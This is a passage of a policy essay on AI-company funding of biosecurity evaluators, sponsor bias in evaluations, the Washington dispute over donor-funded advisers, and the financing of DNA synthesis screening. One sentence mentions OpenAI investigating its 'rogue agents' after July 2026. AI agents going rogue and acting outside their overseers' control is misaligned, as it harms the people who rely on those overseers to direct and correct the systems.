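A company could use its donations to look responsible even if every evaluation were honest. OpenAI could answer calls for stricter rules by pointing out that money from its success was paying for an early warning system. Kaufman called this his largest concern about the grant. He asked people to keep up the pressure on OpenAI and said philanthropy should not become "a license to act recklessly".

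The safeguards against biased findings don't help here. They may make the problem slightly worse, because a gift to an organization known for independence is better cover than a gift to an obvious ally.

Kaufman doubts that the effect is large. He argued that if OpenAI wanted good publicity, it could do better by paying for free museum visits or repairing schools after storms, since many people still dismiss engineered pandemics as science fiction. He is probably right about the general public, but paying for museum visits would not help OpenAI answer a legislator who asks about biological weapons.

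A related worry is that better defences will make companies less careful. If early warning makes an attack less deadly, a company may be more willing to release a riskier model. Kaufman accepts that this effect exists but thinks it is small compared with the legal, reputational and moral reasons to invest in safeguards. The reader who criticized his promises replied that OpenAI was too reckless for those reasons to restrain it. Kaufman largely agreed that OpenAI was reckless but didn't change his mind about the grant. If competition is already pushing OpenAI to move as fast as it can, one grant is unlikely to speed it up much.

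His argument is stronger for this grant than for such grants in general. Detection would reveal an attack earlier but wouldn't prevent the first infections, so nobody could plausibly claim that it made safeguards unnecessary. A company that had paid for respirators, air disinfection and detection across a whole country could make that claim more easily. If a company cited its donations while opposing a particular law or weakening a safeguard, that would be evidence that it was using them as cover. This is worth watching for because people inside a grantee are unlikely to see it happen.

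### Which way a conflict would push

Company money could bias findings towards reassurance or alarm, because either can be profitable. Critics often assume that it makes findings too reassuring, and a good report on a model's safeguards does help to sell the model. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued in Politico's article that fear of catastrophe could lead the government to require licences that only a few large companies could obtain. She named OpenAI and Anthropic as likely to benefit.

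Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich companies most and would not affect smaller ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Which side is right depends largely on how a law is written. A licence required only above a very high level of computing power would spare most start-ups, but a licence that required expensive paperwork from everyone would protect companies that already have lawyers.

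OpenAI has another reason to welcome alarm about engineered viruses, because it owns shares in biodefence companies and alarm should increase demand for defences. Those holdings are tiny compared with its main business, though, so any effect is probably slight.

SecureBio tests both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and receives money connected to each company. Because the two companies compete, a donor with a large stake in Anthropic would benefit from harsh findings about OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation would benefit from harsh findings about Anthropic. OpenAI chose Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, to help investigate its rogue agents after July 2026, so it evidently didn't regard the funding as disqualifying. But if the report had been unfair to OpenAI, people could easily have attributed that to Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

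Bias from company ties could produce a mix of alarming and reassuring findings, because an AI company would probably most like to hear that its model is very capable in biology and refuses to help with misuse. The summary of the GPT-5.5 report comes fairly close to this, but that alone doesn't show bias, since the description may be accurate. OpenAI also lists an evaluation of GPT-5.5's biological abilities by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Comparing the full text of the two assessments would be a better check for bias than judging whether either one is alarming or reassuring overall.

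### Evidence from drug trials

Drug research has the longest record of companies paying for studies of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report results that favoured the sponsor's product. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, though the evidence for this was weaker.

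The standard checks for bad methods didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". An evaluator that follows every item on a list of good practices could have similar biases.

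A bias of this size would also be very hard to find in AI evaluations. Suppose half of independent evaluations favoured the company. If company payment had the same effect as in drug research, about 64% of paid evaluations would. A researcher would need roughly 200 evaluations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard. SecureBio has published only a handful. Even with this bias, more than a third of paid reports would be critical, so one critical report during a grant negotiation cannot rule it out.

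Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others, which suggests a more practical check. Reviewers who don't know who paid for each AI evaluation could compare its summary with its detailed findings, to see whether sponsored reports have gentler summaries. Evaluations of GPT-5.5 would be an obvious place to start.

The comparison with drug trials has limits. A drug company often runs its own trials and chooses what to publish, while SecureBio controls its own analysis. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly when they expect a drug to work, which would raise the rate of favourable results even without bias. The grant to SecureBio's detection division resembles trial sponsorship even less than fees for evaluations do, so the drug evidence is less relevant to it.

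### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and paid them directly. Under this normal system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Factories could often buy an audit for less than the measurements would cost.

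The researchers randomly assigned half the factories to a new system. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated by another team without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

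Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. Kaufman's confidence in his colleagues may be entirely justified, but the Gujarat results are still a reason to fix the arrangement.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. Their study therefore doesn't show that a central fund would work without the surprise checks. Pollution is also easier to check than a judgement about biological danger, on which two competent teams may disagree. But a second team could rerun part of a test on the same version of a model, which would at least catch selective reporting of scores.

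### Remedies for AI evaluations

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes the proposal closest to Gujarat's central fund. AI companies would pay perhaps 0.05% of their investment spending into a common fund. A leading company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, and even the lowest amount in that range would exceed SecureBio's total income in 2024. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that no group worked with one company for too long.

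A pooled fund would stop a company from punishing an evaluator by withholding fees. The company could still withhold access to its models, unless it also had to open them to any evaluator the fund chose. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to start the fund, which is practical but would give companies a say in the early rules.

Randomly assigning evaluators to AI companies would be harder in biology than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, because very few groups can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading AI models, across all subjects. If only two groups are qualified to test a model's knowledge of virology, choosing between them at random changes little, and each will expect to work with the same companies again. Blind scoring may be more useful for now. Experts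 could grade a model's answers without knowing which company made it, though they might sometimes guess the company from the model's style.

Longer grants would reduce the pressure of renewals. An evaluator with a five-year grant could annoy the donor during the first four years with little immediate risk to its funding. But donors are more reluctant to promise so much to a group whose plans may soon be out of date, and the pressure returns as the last year approaches.

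Insurers could pay for evaluations, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This would work better for ordinary harms than for pandemics. No insurer could pay for all the damage from a worldwide outbreak, so insurers would have little reason to spend much on measuring the worst part of the risk.

Governments are the only funders on this list that could compel access. Kaufman favours compulsory evaluations, with official rules about which payments and donations evaluators may accept. The European Union's code of practice for AI already requires companies that sign it to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, but signing is voluntary, and as of January 2026 Meta had refused to sign. Government testing centres have struggled to keep staff, as Berger told Smith. They publish little about what they find, though Britain's institute is a partial exception.

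Official oversight can also become a formality. Brundage and colleagues note that American regulators let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. A government that wants its own AI industry to succeed also has an interest in reassuring results.

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to adopt immediately. It wouldn't remove any pressure, but without it nobody could compare paid and unpaid reports. Organizations would need to disclose their grants as well as the fee for each test. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so anyone looking only at the audit fee would have missed more than half of the money that created the conflict of interest.

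Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying evaluators because there is little evidence on the alternatives. That caution is reasonable for a permanent system, but in the meantime a donor with no stake in an AI company could fund a trial of the Gujarat method, in which a common fund would pay a few evaluators and a second team would rerun a fifth of the tests. The trial would cost little compared with current spending on biosecurity. The hard part would be persuading companies to give the second team access.

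## The Washington dispute over donor-funded advisers, 2023 to 2024

On October 13, 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in the offices that would write America's AI rules, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a fellowship programme it had incubated. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, more than a dozen fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, lead Congress's inquiry into AI, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers.

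Politico wrote about AI, but Horizon also places biologists. Most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and one had helped run the health department's programme for free COVID tests and masks. Damage to Horizon's reputation could therefore also harm biosecurity work.

### RAND and the executive order

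President Biden signed his executive order on AI 17 days after Politico's report. Most of its biological provisions were in section 4, on safety and security. The order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) required companies to report on their most powerful models, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. The reporting threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, a level that probably no existing model had reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

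Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and told the Pentagon to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity. The White House science office had to write a framework for synthesis screening. Agencies that fund life science research would then require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework.

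RAND had helped with the order. At an internal meeting that October, its president, Jason Matheny, said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In mid-December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz later set out both accounts in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

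The match is striking, but it doesn't show who wrote the paragraphs on biology. Several of the ideas were older than RAND's involvement. The health department, for example, published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, before Open Philanthropy had a biosecurity programme. RAND may have supplied the wording for a policy that officials already wanted.

### The House Science Committee's letter

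On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the director of NIST, the standards agency. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would pay outside groups for research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) describes a concern that the money might go to organizations whose research was not transparent.

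The signers asked NIST to award the money openly, to hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and to brief them on the institute's process and spending. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the improvement that comes from answering expert critics, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. Good evaluations might take years to develop, and the members did not want NIST to rush, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

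The signers' announcement of the letter, including the passages they quoted, does not mention RAND or effective altruism. Politico made that connection later in the month, in a story whose headline referred to an AI grant to a "tech-linked think tank". Reporters may well have known which groups the members had in mind, but the claim that Congress warned NIST about RAND rests on press coverage. The members themselves did complain about weak research, and that complaint is more damaging to AI-biosecurity work because it would apply whoever funded the work. 1a3orn had made a similar criticism of the biological evidence a few weeks earlier.

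The signers were not trying to stop the institute. In February 2024, three of them joined a request for $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). Heinrich, Rounds and Young had made a similar request with Senator Maria Cantwell in January, according to *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (Nextgov, 2024).

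The three senators' Horizon fellows may not explain the Senate request, since House members who had just criticized AI safety research asked for the same amount. Their committee had also hosted a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, according to Politico's October report, but its leaders still wrote the critical letter.

In late December, Politico reported criticism of the donors' influence from an AI and biosecurity researcher who stayed anonymous to avoid losing funding. One person's account can't show how common this fear is, but it is relevant to the effects of depending on a few donors, because a researcher with several possible funders would have less to fear from annoying one of them.

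### Cruz's inquiries

The dispute became more partisan in 2024. In July, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the commerce and transportation departments whether outside groups were paying the people who carried out Biden's order, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The White House had announced that agencies had completed all the actions due within 180 days, but they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that staff on loan had done the rest of the work. He acknowledged in his letter to the science foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that agencies could also have given the work to existing employees.

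Cruz's September letter to RAND was angrier and less accurate. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, though Moskovitz and Tuna provided most of its money. He also described Matheny as a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Matheny had left nine months before. He mainly argued that the order would let the government control speech, as he thought it had done on social media, and showed little interest in whether AI could help someone make a virus.

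Later that year Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had tried to influence American AI policy without registering as foreign agents. He singled out Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, which had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco and lobbied federal officials, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). The centre had published the policy paper that 1a3orn examined.

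### The charge of hidden influence

Lazzaro described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert, but much of the funding was public. Cruz's letter to RAND cites Horizon's own list of fellows and two of Open Philanthropy's grant pages.

The arrangements inside government were harder to see. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which can keep paying them. Cruz pointed out that agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office. Anyone who wanted to know which officials had outside salaries would have had to ask each agency, or trace where a group like Horizon had placed people.

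Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the programme independently from the start and that Open Philanthropy was "really hands-off". He said Horizon takes no policy positions and leaves the work to the fellows and their hosts. It also refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. This is a good answer to the charge that the donor gives orders, but a weaker one to the worry about selection, since Horizon's donors and staff could favour applicants who already share their concerns. Horizon says it doesn't screen for ideology, and a person close to it told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

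The charge is more serious for RAND's drafting, because people affected by the order had no way of knowing that a think tank had supplied text for it, whereas anyone could read the September testimony. Officials often ask outside experts for drafts, and the White House was free to reject RAND's. Once Biden had signed the order, RAND could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the text it had sent.

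### The charge of a conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write laws about itself. Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, so the wording goes too far. But its main donor had invested in Anthropic, and at least one fellow had just left OpenAI.

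Zwetsloot, who had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, replied that former employees of AI companies are sometimes quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there. That is plausible, and a lawmaker who wants to regulate these companies needs somebody who knows how they work. A rule that kept fellows away from decisions about a recent employer would deal with the obvious cases, but not with a donor whose interests cover AI policy as a whole.

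Georgetown's CSET, a technology think tank, faced a similar complaint about Ben Buchanan, who left for the White House. Matheny, CSET's founding director, had already moved there and hired Buchanan under the 1970 act. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan then helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

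Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it each month, so taxpayers paid for his White House work, whereas donors pay for Horizon fellowships. The Washington Examiner also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared view doesn't prove that the donor dictated it. On the evidence in these documents, Open Philanthropy's money helped build the institution from which the White House recruited, but the donor did not pay for a particular decision.

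RAND's trouble came mostly from Matheny's overlapping roles. He had founded CSET, once sat on Horizon's advisory board and served briefly on Anthropic's trust. Each role has an innocent explanation, since the field has few experienced people, but together they made it easy for Cruz to describe several organizations as one.

### The charge of distraction from present harms

Critics in Politico's reporting feared that the donor's concern with long-term risks would "divert Congress from more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". They had in mind harms AI was already causing. A senator has limited time for AI, and a fellow who worries about pandemics may lead the senator to spend some of it on that risk.

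Zwetsloot also answered this charge by saying that Horizon worked independently of Open Philanthropy and took no policy positions. Elsewhere in the interview he mentioned fellows who were checking AI tools for unfair treatment of different groups, or studying Russian biotechnology or technology infrastructure in Africa. RAND could point to disagreement among its own staff, so Open Philanthropy's gifts had evidently not produced a single view there. In March 2024 it published *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, a discussion in which five of its experts considered whether AI risks were catastrophic or even existential. A RAND scientist later wrote in Scientific American that his team were sceptics when they began a study of human extinction from AI.

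The order itself is better evidence than these replies. RAND's drafters seem to have concentrated on section 4, and the order had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The biological provisions did not crowd those subjects out of the text. They may have taken time from officials, who had more than 100 tasks to carry out under an order that came with no money from Congress.

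Governments built biological weapons long before anyone worried about AI, so it is also odd to treat these weapons as a distant concern. How much a chatbot adds to the threat is speculative, and critics had good reason to question it in 2023, when the published evidence was thin.

### The charge that large AI companies would benefit

Cruz argued that the order would protect established companies by burdening newcomers with reports and rules. Open Philanthropy had already responded to a similar criticism of licences, saying that rules for the most powerful models would fall mainly on rich companies. The order's general reporting threshold supports that response, since only companies that can afford an enormous training run would reach it.

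The separate threshold for biological models supports Cruz's argument better. It was set low, at 10^23 operations, because specialized biological models are much smaller than chatbots and might still be dangerous. But at that level it could have covered a university laboratory or a well-funded start-up, and a big company could handle the paperwork more easily than either.

These critics wanted different things. Some of Politico's sources thought AI companies needed more rules and that the donor was protecting them from regulation, while Cruz thought it was helping to impose unnecessary rules. By November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, was accusing the donor of hurting the industry. He blamed "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy for American fears about AI, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed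 its harms (Fortune, 2025).

The poll doesn't support Sacks's conclusion. The two countries differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect opinions of AI. He would need evidence that Americans became more worried after hearing from groups the donor had funded. According to Fortune, Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks.

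### Too few technical staff

Horizon and many of its critics agree that the government doesn't have enough people who understand the technology. Cruz's own figures, more than 100 tasks and 150 new AI staff, are good evidence of the shortage. Buchanan defended the 1970 act as a way to bring technical academics into government, and noted that Trump had used it too.

Pay is one reason for the shortage. In 2023, most Horizon fellows received $105,000 a year plus money for health insurance, and recent graduates received $70,000. Zwetsloot said this was far below what companies paid, and that Horizon kept pay modest to attract people who would later accept a government salary. He thought the larger problem was that engineers and government offices didn't know how to find each other. Horizon gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training before they look for a host.

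Zwetsloot also agreed with critics that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needs its own permanent experts. The sums are small by federal standards. The $10 million that members of Congress wanted for the AI Safety Institute was less than Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. If Congress doesn't provide the money, an office that turns away a donor-funded fellow may have nobody to ask about biology, or may ask a company's lobbyist.

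### What happened to the organizations

The dispute clearly hurt the groups' reputations, but it is hard to find an organization that lost its place in Washington because of it. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also recruited Horizon fellows. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted one before he introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND's work, and Good Ventures recorded another gift in May 2025.

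Open Philanthropy said its 2025 renaming mainly reflected its work with other donors. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake into his charity that year to avoid the appearance of conflicts. NIST's AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of these changes can be traced to the dispute alone, and Open Philanthropy's critics continued to criticize it after the renaming.

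The attacks have since broadened. Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, also investigated the Future of Privacy Forum over its support for Biden's order, which Trump had already revoked, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. In September 2026 senior figures in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism as a whole, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). They accused the movement of promoting AI "doom", while critics of the administration called this a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The same week, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questioned the independence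 of groups that warn about AI.

From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite took up effective altruism because it justified their wealth. By November the movement was trying to answer accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

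Finding conservative partners has not solved the donor's problem either. Humans First, a campaign against Big Tech's AI plans that appeals to Trump's supporters, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Kremer, one of the campaigners, said the collaboration had been a good idea in theory but failed because left and right work so differently. A conservative ally may help a biosecurity group get a hearing, but reporters will probably trace the money, and the ally may then look like a front.

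### What happened to the proposals

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. The biosecurity provisions ended because they were part of an order that Republicans had campaigned against as a whole, calling it a burden on innovation and free speech.

Several of them soon returned. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which has a section on biosecurity:

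| Proposal in Biden's order | Under Trump |
|---|---|
| Companies report safety tests of their most powerful models | Ended with the order |
| A lower reporting threshold for biological models | Ended with the order |
| Federally funded researchers buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders | In the plan, with enforcement in place of voluntary assurances |
| Government assesses whether AI models increase biological risk | In the plan, in partnership with AI companies |

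The plan also calls for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Sacks was one of the three officials who signed its introduction, and four months later he attacked Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money", although donors linked to effective altruism had probably provided most of the philanthropic funding for synthesis screening. His objection to the donor evidently did not lead him to reject the proposal.

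Screening survived the dispute, even though RAND had helped to draft the section that contained it. If the dispute had discredited biosecurity itself, screening should have been among the first measures dropped. It survived partly because it has supporters who do not depend on these donors. Many Republicans already worried about laboratory accidents after COVID-19, and officials in both parties worry about foreign weapons programmes.

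The pattern in the table has another possible explanation. The proposals that disappeared placed duties on AI companies, which the administration wanted to free from regulation, whereas screening mostly places duties on DNA suppliers and on scientists with federal grants. The administration might have made the same choices even if Politico had never written about Horizon. The plan is therefore good evidence that biosecurity kept some credibility, but poor evidence of how much it lost because of the dispute.

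Congress also stayed interested. In December 2025 a subcommittee of the Republican-controlled House held a hearing on biosecurity at the intersection of AI and biology. A hearing doesn't commit Congress to passing a law or funding anything, but committee leaders seldom hold one on a subject they think a donor invented.

Some of the damage would leave no public record. A congressional office might decline to meet a group that Coefficient Giving funds, or a biologist might turn down a fellowship to avoid appearing in the next exposé. The attacks of September 2026 were also aimed at AI "doom" in general, and came from more powerful people than the criticism of 2023. A group that presents engineered pandemics mainly as an AI risk is more exposed to such attacks than one that asks for screening of DNA orders or a stockpile of masks.

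## Who pays for DNA screening and pathogen detection in the long run

Official support for DNA synthesis screening survived the Washington dispute, but it doesn't pay for software or staff. Philanthropic grants fund several of the main tools for checking DNA orders and detecting new pathogens, and some of that money runs out within a year.

DNA screening and pathogen detection are hard to finance because they provide a public good. Everyone benefits when an outbreak doesn't happen, whether or not they helped prevent it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a laboratory in Boston spots an engineered virus early, it can't charge the people in Lagos who never catch it. Pannu (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that private markets give companies too little reason to work on biodefence.

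Screening is easier to finance than detection in one respect, because a DNA seller could add the cost of its checks to the price of each order. However, its rivals may not do the same.

### Two sellers and a legal duty

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank IFP, puts the cost of human review at $14.04 per customer checked, compared with $70 to $210 for a typical order of gene-length DNA. Staff at the grantmaker Sentinel Bio wrote the guide.

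Suppose that two sellers each fill 1,000 orders a year, every order comes from a new customer, and each order earns $20 in profit. A seller that checks its customers raises its price by $14 to cover the cost. If its rival doesn't screen, 300 customers leave for the cheaper seller. Yearly profits then look like this:

| | Seller B screens | Seller B doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A screens | A $20,000, B $20,000 | A $14,000, B $26,000 |
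| Seller A doesn't screen | A $26,000, B $14,000 | A $20,000, B $20,000 |

Whatever the rival does, a seller earns $6,000 more by not screening. Neither screens, although both would earn just as much if both did.

A legal duty to screen changes a seller's decision if breaking it costs more than $6,000 on average. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $30,000. Cheaper checks would lower that figure. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer and were at least as accurate as human reviewers. If the sales lost to screening fell in proportion, a seller would gain only about $500 by not screening, and a fine of a little over $2,500 would be enough at the same detection rate. Better software therefore makes a law easier to enforce, but without a law some sellers would still have a reason to skip the checks.

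Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily monitor an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024). But an attacker needs only one careless seller, and about 200 companies make gene-length DNA. Sentinel Bio's modelling suggests that raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and that the benefit rises quickly only above 50% or 60%. Sentinel Bio already favoured mandatory screening, so an outside check of the model would be useful.

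Companies that screen have repeatedly asked governments to make their competitors screen too, as the example predicts. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials made the same request in June 2026, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Large sellers may also like a rule that smaller rivals would find harder to afford. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control its own regulator, among the risks.

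Mandatory screening appears to be worth its cost to society, based on the available estimates. IFP cites British analyses estimating that it would return £3.50 for every £1 spent in the UK, or £150 million a year after costs, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. These estimates depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is, which specialists and superforecasters disagree about by a factor of 100.

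### What the tools cost now

SecureDNA began in 2019 as a project of life scientists, cryptographers and policy analysts. On its website, it promises free screening everywhere "thanks to philanthropic support".

Its software cuts each order into fragments as short as 30 letters of genetic code and scrambles them using several separate servers. A database then compares the scrambled fragments with fragments of dangerous sequences scrambled the same way. This keeps the customer's design hidden from the database and the list of hazards hidden from the seller. When Baum and colleagues ran 67 million letters of real orders through the system, it rejected 0.41% of the genes, all closely related to a listed hazard.

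The computing needed to screen DNA is cheap. The prototype used about $8,000 of computing a year, and Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made in the world for the next five years. A very large DNA seller would need three $2,000 desktop computers of its own.

Staff cost far more than computing. The paper lists twelve authors affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation. If half of them worked there full-time for $100,000 each, their pay would be 75 times the prototype's computing bill. Somebody also has to keep adding new threats to the database after the software is finished.

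The other well-known free tool is the Common Mechanism, now called Commec, which started at NTI and which sellers can run on their own computers. Coefficient Giving has given NTI's biosecurity programme more than $29 million, including a 2023 grant that partly covered safeguards for gene synthesis. In February 2024 NTI spun the work out into IBBIS, a foundation in Geneva, with $3 million from Founders Pledge, according to Longterm Wiki.

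Four people work on Commec, IBBIS's screening tool, some of them part-time or on fellowships. IBBIS describes its finances in *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, an application on the crowdfunding site Manifund. Most of its money in the previous 12 months had come from Sentinel Bio, whose grants went mainly to standards and policy work. Apart from small overheads, none of that money paid for developing Commec or persuading DNA sellers to use it. IBBIS asked for up to $265,000, largely to employ one person to approach sellers in countries such as China, India and Brazil.

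That work is slow. IBBIS reported that adoption takes a median of seven months from first contact. Its latest quarterly percentages are consistent with a rise from 28 to 34 in the number of organizations using, testing or considering Commec.

SecureBio's detection work costs much more. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million is five times what Open Philanthropy gave the same programme in February 2025, and SecureBio plans to spend it over one year. The main aim is to cut the time from collecting a sample to getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections double every four days, an alarm eleven days earlier comes when about a seventh as many people have caught the disease.

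Most of the time saved should come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and quicker data processing. SecureBio also wants to reach an average of 80 billion read pairs a week. A read pair is two short stretches of genetic code from the ends of one fragment. Detecting a new virus in wastewater takes a huge number of them because the virus makes up such a small part of the material. The laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but was running well below that because it couldn't afford enough sequencing consumables. The grant will also extend nasal swabbing to three more cities and pay people to look for ways to evade the system.

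### Why this is far from national coverage

Eighty samples a week is enough to test 11 places every day, or 40 places twice a week. An outbreak that begins somewhere else has to spread to one of those places before SecureBio can find it. The three days start when somebody collects the sample. At a site sampled weekly, a virus that arrives just after one collection won't be picked up until the next, nearly a week later.

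The grant comes to about $4,100 per sample if it is spread over a full year at 80 samples a week. This overstates the cost of sequencing, because the money also pays for swabbing, testing and one-time improvements by SecureBio. At that price, Snyder-Beattie's upper figure of $100 million a year for detection would cover one sample a day from about 66 places, so he probably assumes much lower costs or less frequent sampling.

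SecureBio says that a system able to protect a country would take significantly more money and effort. It still has to confirm that its methods don't systematically miss some classes of virus. The year's work is meant to show funders that fast detection is possible and what a larger system would cost.

### Screening rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. Anyone with federal life science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with a system that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for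 at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution that breaks it can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

Suppliers will pay for most of these checks and presumably raise their prices. Since their customers hold federal grants, taxpayers will cover part of the cost, which is a reasonable way to pay for something that protects everyone.

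The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, so a seller with only private customers can keep avoiding the expense. A later administration could also rewrite the policy. Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 would apply more widely. The House bill dates from August 31, 2026 and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

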